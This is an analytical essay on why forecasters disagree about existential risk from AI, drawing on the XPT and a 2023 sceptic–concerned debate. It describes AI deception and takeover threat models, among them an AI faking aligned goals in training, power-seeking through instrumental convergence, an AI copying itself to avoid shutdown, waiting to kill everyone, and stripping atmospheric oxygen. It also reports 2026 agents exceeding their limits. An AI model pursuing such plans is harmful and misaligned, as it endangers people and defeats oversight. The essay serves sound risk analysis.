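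The study's definition of existential catastrophe also matters here. A concerned participant said that humanity being reduced to a few million hunter-gatherers might still count, since world output would be below the study's limit of $1 trillion a year. Blake, one of the sceptics, replied that output would have to stay that low for a million years.

Several of the replies describe ways an AI could kill people without targeting them individually. An XPT team suggested that an AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another that it might cool the planet to suit its computers. Either would kill people even in remote parts of the Sahara and Papua New Guinea, without the AI having to find them. A concerned debater described a slower scenario in which AI first makes the world much richer and wins public support, so that fewer people live in inaccessible places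 and the system knows where they are. Others argued that people's failure to think of a workable method is not very reassuring, since a much more intelligent system could think of methods that people can't.

In one exchange, a concerned participant asked whether the sceptics would change their minds if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Two of them said this might sway them, and one compared it to people's attitude to ants, which we mostly leave alone but might remove if it took so little effort. As a rough guide, the participant suggested that if AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would grow to about 66 times its starting size, and exterminating humanity would probably still take more than 0.1% of the AI's resources unless the AI also invented some radically new technology. At 30% a year for 30 years, the economy would grow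 more than 2,600-fold, and extermination would fairly likely take less than 0.1%.

The participant's growth figures are guesses, but the exchange shows that a low estimate based on remoteness also assumes AI won't come to dominate the economy. Remoteness protects people well against present weapons and against an AI that controls only a small part of the economy, but much less against one that controls nearly everything and has decades to act.

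### Few goals call for human extinction

The sceptics agreed that an AI could have dangerous goals but saw no good reason to think that such goals were much more likely than others. A powerful system might be benevolent, indifferent, or more interested in pure mathematics than in people. One sceptic put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15% and suspected that other sceptics would find even that too high. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens, but no society has ever tried to kill every cockroach on Earth. If the argument is right, it lowers the probability of an early step in the chain of events leading to catastrophe, because most capable systems would never try to cause one.

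Harming people also uses energy and invites retaliation, which is why predators are careful about when they attack. One sceptic thought deception would take up so much of a system's capacity that honest systems would tend to perform better. Another thought that the more able an AI is to exterminate people, the less it needs to, because it has less reason to fear them. An XPT team wondered why a system seeking resources would fight over the Earth when space has far more.

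Grace argues that almost any goal would be easier to achieve for someone who already ruled the universe, including her own wish for a good romance. But trying to take over would be a terrible way to find one, because the attempt would take too much effort and be too likely to fail. Taking over might be easier for an AI than for a person, but it would have to be enormously easier to be the best way to increase a shop's market share. Many goals are also short-term. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no use for a plan that takes ten years.

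She also questions whether useful AI systems need to pursue goals so single-mindedly. The standard argument for danger best fits a utility maximiser, an agent that always takes the action it expects to produce the most of what it values, and so has a reason to control anything that might help. Customers may not want such an agent, for the same reason that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. An AI working for Walmart could make plans and forecast sales without ever considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains, because its training produced the habits of a good retail manager rather than a drive to maximise profit by any means.

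A related hope is that AI will learn human values from human data. One sceptic expected future systems to "grow up" with these values, since each generation would build on earlier systems trained on human material. Yudkowsky has defended the opposing view that human values are fragile, so that leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future with almost nothing of value in it. Grace answers by comparing values to faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on many photographs almost never does. The generator's errors are small, and small errors in values may be tolerable because people's values already differ.

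The main reply to the sceptics is that although few final goals involve killing people, most give a system a reason to seek power, which is what worried Carlsmith. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. A system that only wanted to increase the balance in a bank account would have a reason to stop people from interfering, and later to use their land and energy. One concerned debater argued that a system willing to kill 60% of humanity probably wouldn't care enough about the other 40% to spare them.

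The two groups argued over how general this tendency is. A sceptic had shared an article claiming that almost any realistic limit on extreme behaviour in training would remove the problem. Wesley, on the concerned side, replied that the mathematical results in a paper by Turner hold for a wide class of agents, including some whose rewards level off once they have enough of what they want and some with limited ability to search for better plans. Another sceptic objected that Turner's paper left out the more intricate goals that general AI would probably have, and that a second paper Wesley had shared contained no evidence of how real systems behave.

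The concerned group were not reassured by human data either. A person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like one, and an AI could imitate people without sharing their motives. It might then behave differently from them in a new situation. A commenter on Grace's essay added that her comparison leaves out how much easier faces are to check. Anyone would notice if a face had no nose, but people might not notice that a system lacked a value until it had the power to act on the values it did have. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands it is in training and pretends to have the right goals, since its real goals could be almost anything. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue more broadly that her objections either already have answers or disappear if one states the case for risk slightly differently.

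Counting an AI's possible goals gives little support to either side, because nobody will pick its goals at random. Training and commercial pressure will select them, and both could favour helpful systems or ones that merely look helpful. Instrumental convergence shows that power would be useful to many systems, but not that seizing it would be worth the effort and risk. Grace is right that this is a question of quantity. However, a takeover requires less effort and carries less risk as AI becomes more capable, so an argument that holds for a system slightly more capable than people may fail for one that is vastly more capable.

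Grace also compares AI with corporations, which pursue profit, seek power and have goals that don't quite match those of society, yet people do not expect corporations to end the world. She anticipates the objection that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate, and replies that the case for AI risk should then state which differences matter. That is a fair demand, but it shows that the case is incomplete rather than wrong. Grace gives no probability. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

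Rosenberg and colleagues asked about three ways that AI might lead to human extinction by 2100. The forecasts suggest that disagreement about what AI systems would do matters more than disagreement about whether humanity could survive an attack.

| Route to extinction by 2100 | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
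| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |

The gap between the groups is by far the smallest for misuse, where people intend the harm. If the groups disagreed mainly about how hard people are to kill, the ratio for misuse should be closer to the other two. The difference may arise partly because the concerned group thinks an AI acting on its own would be more capable than anything people could direct. But the sceptics do not find AI's own motives especially threatening, since they considered deliberate extinction by people slightly more likely than deliberate extinction by AI.

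### Early harm would provoke a response

The sceptics expected people to anticipate problems and act on them. They thought companies would test important systems thoroughly and hackers would expose weaknesses. One had become more confident that governments would regulate AI after seeing how they reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Another compared society to an immune system: harm done by an AI would provoke defences against worse harm, so an early disaster would not by itself raise this person's forecast. Expecting such responses lowers the estimated probability that a local failure will spread, a step to which superforecasters gave 5% and Carlsmith gave 40%.

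People might also refuse to give AI dangerous powers. Some XPT participants saw no reason to let an AI control nuclear weapons, since the delays built into nuclear warfare mean that faster decisions bring little benefit, while a misread sensor could start a war. Grace expects distrust to restrain the use of AI even without laws. If an employer cannot verify a system's goals, a person with simpler tools may be the better choice for sensitive work, even if they perform somewhat worse.

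Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that regulation can keep up with new high-stakes uses. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. It led to new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Their approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and adapt, and their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, extends this to more diffuse harms. Resilience does not require anyone to predict which failure will happen, but society must survive the first serious failure well enough to learn from it.

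Other AI systems might also help prevent a catastrophe. A concerned debater gave the clearest version of this argument while describing the best case for the other side. The debater argued that most stories of AI takeover assume a system much smarter than all its rivals, not just smarter than people. If progress is smooth, there will instead be many systems of nearly equal ability, and some will have a stake in keeping military computers secure and existing institutions in place. Some sceptics similarly imagined AI systems that search for misaligned ones, and others that check on the searchers.

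The concerned group replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems. They pointed to Cold War nuclear near-misses, including the Cuban missile crisis, and to weak action on climate change even among people who believed it threatened human survival. A company may also gamble on a system that it thinks has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 30% chance of making the company extremely rich, because it would keep the profit while everyone would share the loss.

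Military pressure could also weaken the rule about nuclear weapons. XPT participants who were more worried noted that armed forces want to respond faster to a suspected attack, which gives them a reason to bring AI into the decision. Others feared that a sudden jump in capability would leave no time to respond, or that people would dismiss the threat because it sounds strange. Rival AI systems would not necessarily protect anyone either, and one team described a future in which they fight each other for control and wipe out humanity as a by-product.

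Whether a response works depends mostly on what kind of warning comes first. If clumsy systems cause visible accidents, regulators have something to act on, and it is reasonable to expect at least some action. They would get no such warning from a system that behaves well until it is too late to resist. A balance among AI systems helps only while no system pulls far ahead and the present order serves the goals of the systems that defend it.

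A forecast that counts on people to be careful can undermine itself, a problem one sceptic called the "warning paradox". His estimate was low partly because AI safety researchers' estimates were high, since he expected their worry to make them work hard on the problem. If they read his forecast and relaxed, it would lose part of its justification.

### Later deadlines and smaller catastrophes

A forecast of extinction by 2100 has both a deadline and a death toll, and several of the sceptics' reasons apply to only one of these. The table sorts the reasons by whether they would still lower the risk after 2100 and whether they would also lower the risk of a catastrophe at the 10% threshold.

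| Argument | After 2100 | Catastrophe at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, difficult tasks and adoption cause delay | Little effect once the delay is over | Lowers it, though less for misuse of simpler AI |
| Remote people would survive | Weaker as technology improves | No effect |
| Few goals require extinction | Still applies if true of later systems | Little effect on accidents or misuse |
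| AI absorbs human values | Still applies if later training preserves them | Lowers it, except where people direct the harm |
| Early harm leads to regulation | Still applies if institutions keep up | Smaller effect, since the early harm could itself be this large |
| AI systems restrain each other | Still applies while none pulls far ahead | Uncertain, since a conflict between them could kill many people |

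Many sceptics said they expected any AI catastrophe to come after 2100. One said that their view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time to develop superintelligence, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time after that for it to kill everybody. Blake put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.2%, but reported a 4% chance of extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform, although the two questions may have differed in other ways.

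Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI (extinction, mass death or very low well-being) in three separate periods, and the sceptics as a group showed the same pattern.

| When the bad outcome happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The concerned group thought that if humanity avoided disaster this century, it would probably be safe afterwards. The sceptics expected more danger in the next century than in this one, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI systems will generally have harmless goals or that institutions will always cope. Many of them must have given low estimates for 2100 in large part because they expected change to be slow. But the sceptics' median probability that none of these outcomes would occur over the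 whole thousand years was still 70%, so they did not think disaster was inevitable.

Delay can also lower the eventual risk, rather than only postpone it, if people use the time to make AI safer. Some XPT participants expected the field of AI safety to keep growing and thought AI systems would help with the research. Others doubted that safety research was keeping pace with AI progress. They cited a Hypermind forecasting tournament in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the one somewhat related to safety. They acknowledged that this was a single data point.

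The death toll specified in a forecasting question matters as much as the date. Eight hundred million deaths would meet the 10% threshold even if every village in the Sahara survived. An AI would not need hostile goals to cause them. One sceptic thought a collapse of civilisation was much more likely than extinction, and could follow from an electromagnetic weapon or a faulty genetic modification to a major crop such as rice. XPT participants mentioned engineered pathogens, nuclear escalation and supply chain disruption. Some still thought killing even 10% of humanity was logistically difficult and had little precedent, but these routes need far less reach than extinction does.

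The debaters' forecasts give a rough idea of how much the difficulty of killing everyone contributes to low estimates. The sceptics' median for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years was about eight times their final median for existential catastrophe (1% against 0.12%). For the concerned group, the first median was only 1.6 times the second (32% against 20%). Asked why, one concerned participant said that anything able to kill 60% of people would probably be smart enough to wait until it could kill everyone.

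Asking about the deaths of 60% of people instead of existential catastrophe therefore cuts the ratio between the two groups' estimates from about 170 to 32. The prospect of survivors explains a good part of the sceptics' very low extinction figures, but the groups still disagree widely about an event that would kill almost five billion people. Blake's estimate rose from 0.1% to 1.5% after the same change in the question. Wesley, the other person on the call, concluded that they mostly disagreed about how soon anything would be able to kill that many people.

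## Reasons drawn from history and from how far to trust arguments

Blake and Wesley also disagreed about how to use the past. On their call, Wesley said that comparisons with earlier events help less here than in most forecasts, while Blake thought that reality usually overwhelms theory. Rosenberg and colleagues saw a similar division between the two groups. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species displaced others, as people displaced large mammals on most continents.

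### Choosing a comparison

Many forecasters start with how often something happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class, then adjust for what is different this time. Choosing a reference class is fairly easy for car accidents but harder for AI, because none of the many things it resembles is a close match.

Blake compared the case for AI doom with earlier predictions of disaster, such as the "population bomb", the panic over Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug. He also included nuclear war but admitted that it was too early to judge that prediction. Such a list could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. Blake also thought the warnings had been useful in pointing out risks, so people may have prevented some of the disasters by acting on them.

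In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to list the classes to which superhuman AI could be compared and estimate the risk each comparison implies. The table gives the chance of human extinction over fifty years if superhuman AI is a typical member of each class.

| Comparison class | Lowest estimate | Average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 0% | 6.69% | 67% |
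| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 3.94% | 6.33% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | near 0% | 2.29% | 58.5% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.005% | 0.056% |

The averages for species and for known threats differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Freitas-Groff got starting probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in six, depending on how he combined the classes. He calls the exercise rough and recommends adjusting the results in light of other arguments.

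The choice of cases within a class matters almost as much. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average for a great ape is therefore 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. Averaged over about 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. Freitas-Groff also quotes Carlsmith's point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never had the power to decide what happens to mice as a species. Whether AI will be more like a human or an average primate is close to the original question of how powerful it will become.

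For inventions, the problem is that none has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff used a standard formula that begins as if half a case had ended in extinction and half a case had not, and then adds the real cases. After n inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is

0.5 / (n + 1)

A record of seven harmless inventions gives an estimate of 6.25%, and 81 give 0.61%, roughly the two ends of his range. An estimate of 0.1% would require 499. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that a different starting assumption would change these estimates, but without one, a short list of failed prophecies can't support a very low forecast.

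His averages also show how much each side in the debate had to rely on something other than history. A forecaster who used only the species and known-threat classes would have to give the species class less than 2% of the weight to reach the sceptics' final median of 0.12%. No weighting of the five averages reaches the concerned group's 20%. To start that high, a forecaster would have to treat humans as the only relevant species or rely on arguments about AI itself. The comparison is loose because the debaters were forecasting a slightly wider event with a different deadline.

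Critics of this method complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the comparisons it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. It can also change a forecast, as when a concerned participant lowered theirs from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that related species had survived the arrival of humans more often than expected.

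The sceptics' preference for slow change has a good record on ordinary questions, but a short record makes it look more reliable than it is. Suppose a global disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. A decade would have an 82% chance of passing without one, and after such a decade a forecaster who always said 0% would score better than one who correctly said 2%.

### Arguments with many untested steps

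Three sceptics named the number of steps between today's AI and extinction as their main disagreement with the other side. Their point was partly about multiplying probabilities, but they also doubted that long theoretical arguments are strong evidence. Stella, one of the concerned participants, included this doubt in her list of the sceptics' best arguments. She wrote that the case for existential risk depends on several steps without direct evidence and on vague concepts such as "intelligence", and that arguments of that type are often wrong.

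Wesley disagreed with the description and thought the basic case was short: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. Each part of this summary still contains disputed claims, so its brevity does little to resolve the disagreement.

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) objects mainly to estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. Many of the arguments he had absorbed were about an idealised reasoner or a much stronger version of an early rule-based program, and he was unsure which of these worries apply to systems that learn from data. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but thinks this is little evidence about particular dangers in the near future,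 which may first appear in limited and less harmful forms.

Sempere draws a comparison with the proposal to replace other taxes with a tax on the value of land. The supply of land is fixed, so in theory the tax distorts nobody's decisions. The reasoning looks sound, but applying it requires measuring what the land would be worth without its buildings, which is difficult. He expects similar trouble when people apply arguments about "intelligence" or "goals" to real machines.

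He also worries about who produces the arguments. A small, clever community has spent years building the case for danger, but no comparable group has worked on the case against, because people who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. A newcomer may therefore lose every argument with the specialists even if the specialists are wrong, much as a casual atheist may lose to a professional theologian. Eleven sceptics were paid to work on the subject for the 2023 debate, which partly filled this gap, but they worked part-time for two months, compared with the specialists' years of full-time research.

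A commenter who thought the risk extremely high replied that learned systems are more worrying than older designs, because their makers have few ways to control what happens inside them. The weakness of present systems might mean only that the danger is further off. The commenter thought the imbalance of effort mattered less once people had been arguing for so long, since few major considerations could remain undiscovered. Outside the AI safety community, social pressure instead discourages people from taking the risk seriously, because the idea sounds like science fiction.

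The reply is most convincing where it distinguishes a later danger from a smaller one. It is weaker on selection, because a long debate among people who mostly agree can still miss something. But Sempere's objections don't lead to a very low number, since his own estimate was about 10%.

His suggestion is to separate what an argument implies from how far one trusts it. Suppose an argument implies an 80% risk, and a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that its concepts are sound. If they aren't, the forecaster would put the risk at 1%. The overall estimate is

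0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 1% = 40.5%

To reach 10%, the forecaster would have to give the argument only about an 11% chance of being sound. To reach 0.1%, they would have to give it less than one chance in 800, even if they saw no risk when the argument is unsound. General distrust of theory can hardly justify a chance that low, so a forecaster at 0.1% also needs specific reasons to think the argument fails or implies a much smaller risk.

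Doubt about one's own reasoning can also raise a low estimate. One sceptic in the debate had forecast 0.2%, then worked through Carlsmith's premises and got about a hundredth of that. They had been "hedging up", partly because the date was too far away for them to have any idea what would happen. They then lowered the forecast only to 0.1%, about fifty times the figure they had calculated.

### Demonstrations and the burden of proof

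Many sceptics wanted evidence from real systems. They accepted that an AI might seek power to achieve some other goal, but thought the theory showed only that this was possible. A moderator asked Blake about an AI that is told to make a dinner reservation but instead copies itself, gathers resources and avoids shutdown. Blake called this a "somewhat useful" test. He already found such behaviour plausible, and he thought a limited scare might lower the risk by alarming people. Physical harm would move his forecast slightly, and continued or escalating harm would move it further.

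Blake's estimate would also barely change. If a leading model showed by 2030 that it could deceive human experts for a sustained period, his estimate would rise from 0.20% to 0.22%. This is consistent, since he also thought extinction was physically difficult. But it means evidence of dangerous behaviour would settle only a small part of his disagreement with the concerned group. Demanding demonstrations also works best if danger grows gradually, as Sempere expects, and systems don't hide it.

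Each side thought the other was making the extraordinary claim and should have to prove it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who made the case for slow adoption, assign the burden of proof on political grounds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of restrictions, such as a ban on releasing open models, therefore have to justify their estimates. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor examine why forecasts might be too high and deliberately leave out why they might be too low.

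One reader, Englander, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. This objection seems right. A government can use a burden of proof to decide what to do when the evidence is poor, but that doesn't make the risk small. Similarly, courts acquit defendants who are probably guilty if the evidence falls short, so an acquittal isn't an estimate of the probability of guilt.

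### Expecting to raise a forecast

The sceptic began the debate at 0.000001%, or one in 100 million, but saw an even chance of raising this estimate within seven years. The sceptic first responded by raising it tenfold, to one in ten million. That correction requires no view about AI, only the rule that a person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

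The rule follows because an unconditional probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones. If the condition is that some news arrives, the conditional probabilities are the forecasts the person should hold after learning whether it has. If one is above today's forecast, the other must be below it. The sceptic had an even chance of ending up with a higher forecast or roughly the same one, so the average had to exceed one in 100 million.

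The participant was right to raise the estimate, but the factor of ten was a guess. The right correction depends on how far the forecast would rise, which the participant didn't say. A tenfold increase is right if alarming events would raise the forecast to 19 times the original, because the average of 1 and 19 is 10. If they would raise it to 0.1% instead, today's figure should be about 0.05%, which is 50,000 times the original.

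Keeping the original forecast would have made sense only if seven uneventful years would lower it. Even then, a rise that had a 50% chance of happening could at most double the forecast, and only if the forecast would otherwise fall to zero.

The rule allows a forecast that will probably rise. Pruss (2023) discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Alan Hájek about a cable installer who will come between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., with an even chance of morning or afternoon. As the morning passes without a visit, an afternoon visit becomes more likely. If arrival is equally likely at any moment, there is a 75% chance that the installer has not come by 10 a.m., and the probability of an afternoon visit is then two-thirds. There is a 25% chance that the installer has already come, and the probability is then zero. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each case, is still 50%.

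Carlsmith applies the rule to people who become much more worried about AI each time a company releases a better model. Their reaction makes sense if the progress surprised them. If they had expected it and knew that seeing it would frighten them, they should have been more worried beforehand. Someone who gives a low estimate today but expects impressive systems in a few years should ask how worried those systems would make them.

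*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* questions the advice that anyone whose concern has grown steadily for years should immediately raise their estimate to where the trend is heading. A current estimate should equal the average of the estimates a forecaster expects to hold later, but a steady rise can be consistent with this rule. Someone at 10% might expect a 90% chance of moving to 11% and a 10% chance of falling to 1%, and these average 10%. The rule also applies only to changes that new evidence would justify. A forecaster who expects to become more worried because their friends will be has no reason to raise the estimate now.

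### Doing without the number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these probabilities, high or low. They see three possible ways to justify one. The first is past cases, but they think extinction caused by AI is too unlike anything in the past. The second is a reliable model. Scientists have one for asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones and calculate how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe, but no such model exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

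They argue that a good track record does not make these judgements trustworthy, because it would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. The two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. The better forecaster would need to answer on the order of 100 million questions to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under logarithmic scoring, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

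This is a strong argument against using ordinary forecasting records to choose between 1% and one in a million, but a weaker argument that the true figure is near the lower end. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasts are inflated, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it and because logarithmic scoring severely penalizes anyone who gives too low a probability to something that happens. That penalty could not be applied after extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

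In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He retells the story of a mainframe company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the planners had not thought seriously about whether the power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Harford thinks they needed a science-fiction writer more than another graph. He wants serious discussion of how to regulate AI and prevent disasters, and questions whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start it.

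Molly Hickman, who helped write the report on the 2023 debate and later worked at Metaculus, defends giving numerical probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. "Negligible", for example, means different things to different readers. Governments must also divide money between AI, climate change and asteroids, which requires some view of how large each risk is.

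Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark in their essay that this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies an unstated limit for optimism of about 0.015%.

Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, including one in an example of Hickman's. She imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of a huge cyberattack that would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. By the rule of expected revision, the possible attack alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, so the person's current estimate is at least ten times too low. Nobody could have caught this if the person had said only that the risk was tiny but would become worrying after an attack.

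Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help across a range of estimates, including a negligible one. Cheap measures may qualify, but the case for costly ones depends on the approximate probability of catastrophe. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by a tenth. If the same money could save 80,000 lives elsewhere, the policy is worthwhile when the chance is above 0.1%. The XPT's superforecasters, who put the chance at 2.13%, and its AI experts, who put it at 12%, should both support it. If the money could save four million lives elsewhere, the threshold is 5% and only the AI experts should support it.

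A decision often doesn't require a precise estimate, but it still depends on whether the risk is above or below the threshold. Blake saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both were far too high. Gus, another sceptic, also considered 1% a high risk.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also pointed out that AI risk has no clear baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance of disaster if nobody tries to prevent it, but AI companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. A single p(doom) therefore includes a guess about these efforts and about future laws. To choose a policy, a government needs one estimate with the policy and one without it, and most published forecasts provide neither.

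## What forecasters expect instead of catastrophe

Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance gives a 99.9% chance to futures without one, which could range from a golden age to a police state. A participant in the 2023 debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters suggested asking about these futures directly. Rosenberg and colleagues then divided the possibilities for the years to 2100 into eleven mutually exclusive outcomes and asked everyone for the probability of each. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly used five options, from extremely good to extremely bad, so the eleven outcomes give an unusually detailed picture of what people with low estimates expect.

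### Eleven outcomes by 2100

The survey defines "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, and counts it as having arrived once more than 60% of a panel of US economists agree that it has. Well-being is measured by the average rating, from 0 to 10, that people in the median country give their own lives. The median country for 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7. For all their answers, respondents assumed that nothing other than AI causes human extinction.

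| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI, or people using it, more than halves the population | 1% | 5% |
| Powerful AI deployed, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI deployed, well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
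| Well-being below 4, mainly through deliberate misuse | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through AI that nobody directs to do harm | 2.5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI built but not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI never built | 10% | 12% |
| Something else | 1% | 4% |
| Sum of the medians | 78% | 91.5% |

The medians of a group's answers don't have to add up to 100%, even when each person's answers do. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is then 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. Missing answers may also have affected the sums. Five sceptics and two concerned participants left "something else" blank, and the organisers discarded one sceptic's answers about well-being because of a mistake in their own wording.

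The sceptics' medians add up to further below 100%, which suggests that they disagreed more about which outcome was most likely. Roughly a quarter of them gave well-being above 8 a probability of 38% or more, although their median was only 13.5%. Scaling the medians up to total 100% would therefore produce a forecast that perhaps nobody held.

Even so, the groups clearly disagreed about what a future without severe harm from AI would look like. The sceptics thought it most likely that powerful AI comes into wide use and well-being stays in the middle band, which includes its present level. The concerned group thought it most likely that well-being rises above 8, on a scale where Bolivia scores about 5.7. If people deploy powerful AI and well-being stays at 4 or more, the medians imply about a 79% chance of well-being above 8 for the concerned group and 35% for the sceptics.

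The people most afraid of AI were also the most hopeful about it, probably because they expected it to be extremely powerful. The sceptics, who gave low probabilities of extinction, had fairly modest expectations of AI in general.

The two bands for acceptable well-being can also include catastrophes, because they only require that the population stay above half its 2023 level. If AI killed 800 million people and the survivors went on to live well, that would be a catastrophe at the 10% threshold but would still count as the best outcome in the table. Readers therefore can't work out a forecaster's probability of catastrophe by subtracting these answers from 100%.

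### What the sceptics had in mind

The organisers read the sceptics' written explanations and held three follow-up calls to find out what they expected. Some thought AI would remain closer to a tool than to an agent with plans of its own, and that its effects on the world would resemble those of the internet. Others expected AI agents but thought the results would be largely good for people, because human institutions or other AI systems would keep the agents in check or the agents would share human values. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits are some evidence against the idea that AI will remain a tool. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people can keep agents under control, since nobody expected control to work perfectly from the start.

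Another possibility was that people and AI would change together and gradually merge. This doesn't fit any row of the table well, and the sceptics' median for "something else" was only 1%, so those who took it seriously may have put it under high or middling well-being. It is also unclear whether merging should count as survival. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), a philosophical analysis of how humanity might escape destruction by AI, treats merging as a special case of AI that shares human goals. But it also cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's remark that we regard early hominids as extinct, not as having turned into us.

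A much grimmer expectation was that AI would cause civilisation to collapse, through mass deaths, wars or economic disaster, but that humanity would recover and then either control AI or decide not to build it. A forecaster could think this quite likely and still report a tiny probability of existential catastrophe, because under the debate's definition, a collapse had to last at least a million years to count.

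The remaining possibility was that people would show restraint in deploying powerful AI, which the sceptics thought five times as likely as the concerned group did. AI that few people use has fewer chances to do harm, but that is little evidence of how it would behave if everyone used it.

In the follow-up calls, two sceptics also cited a shortage of useful training data as a reason to expect slow change. They thought there was a limit to how much AI would gain from reading text, and they would revise their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data much as people do.

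### Severe harm that humanity survives

Six of the eleven outcomes count as severe harm: the three routes to extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and the two ways for well-being to fall below 4. The sceptics' median probability of such harm before 2100 is 7.6%, about 60 times their median for existential catastrophe. Their medians for the three routes to extinction total 0.06%, so nearly all of the 7.6% is harm that humanity would survive.

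The severe harm that the sceptics considered most likely was misery that people cause on purpose. The survey's example was a global surveillance state. The sceptics gave such outcomes a 4% chance, twice the concerned group's figure. They also gave a higher probability than the concerned group did to AI making life miserable without anyone directing it to. The concerned group's median for any severe harm before 2100 was 35%, and its medians for the three routes to extinction add up to 15.5%. The two groups differed by a factor of less than five on severe harm, compared with about 170 on existential catastrophe. A sceptic with a very low p(doom) could reasonably support strict controls on surveillance or on the concentration of power.

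The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were closer still, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, and even this gap depends partly on how the medians are combined. The 30% comes from subtracting the sceptics' median for "none of these" from 100%. Adding up the medians for the separate periods instead gives 39.6% for the sceptics and 39% for the concerned group. Each group had only eleven people, so the most one can conclude is that both thought severe harm from AI was fairly likely within a thousand years.

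The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed far more about when AI would displace people as the main force in the world, meaning that AI would have at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The sceptics gave 2450 and the concerned group gave 2045. A forecaster who names 2450 thinks the odds reach about even in that year, so we can't tell from the dates how likely each group thought this was by 2100.

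Some participants didn't think this change was bad. The sceptic who expected AI to "grow up" with human values assumed that a vastly superintelligent system would take power, and they would usually be upset if it did not.

### Takeover without mass death

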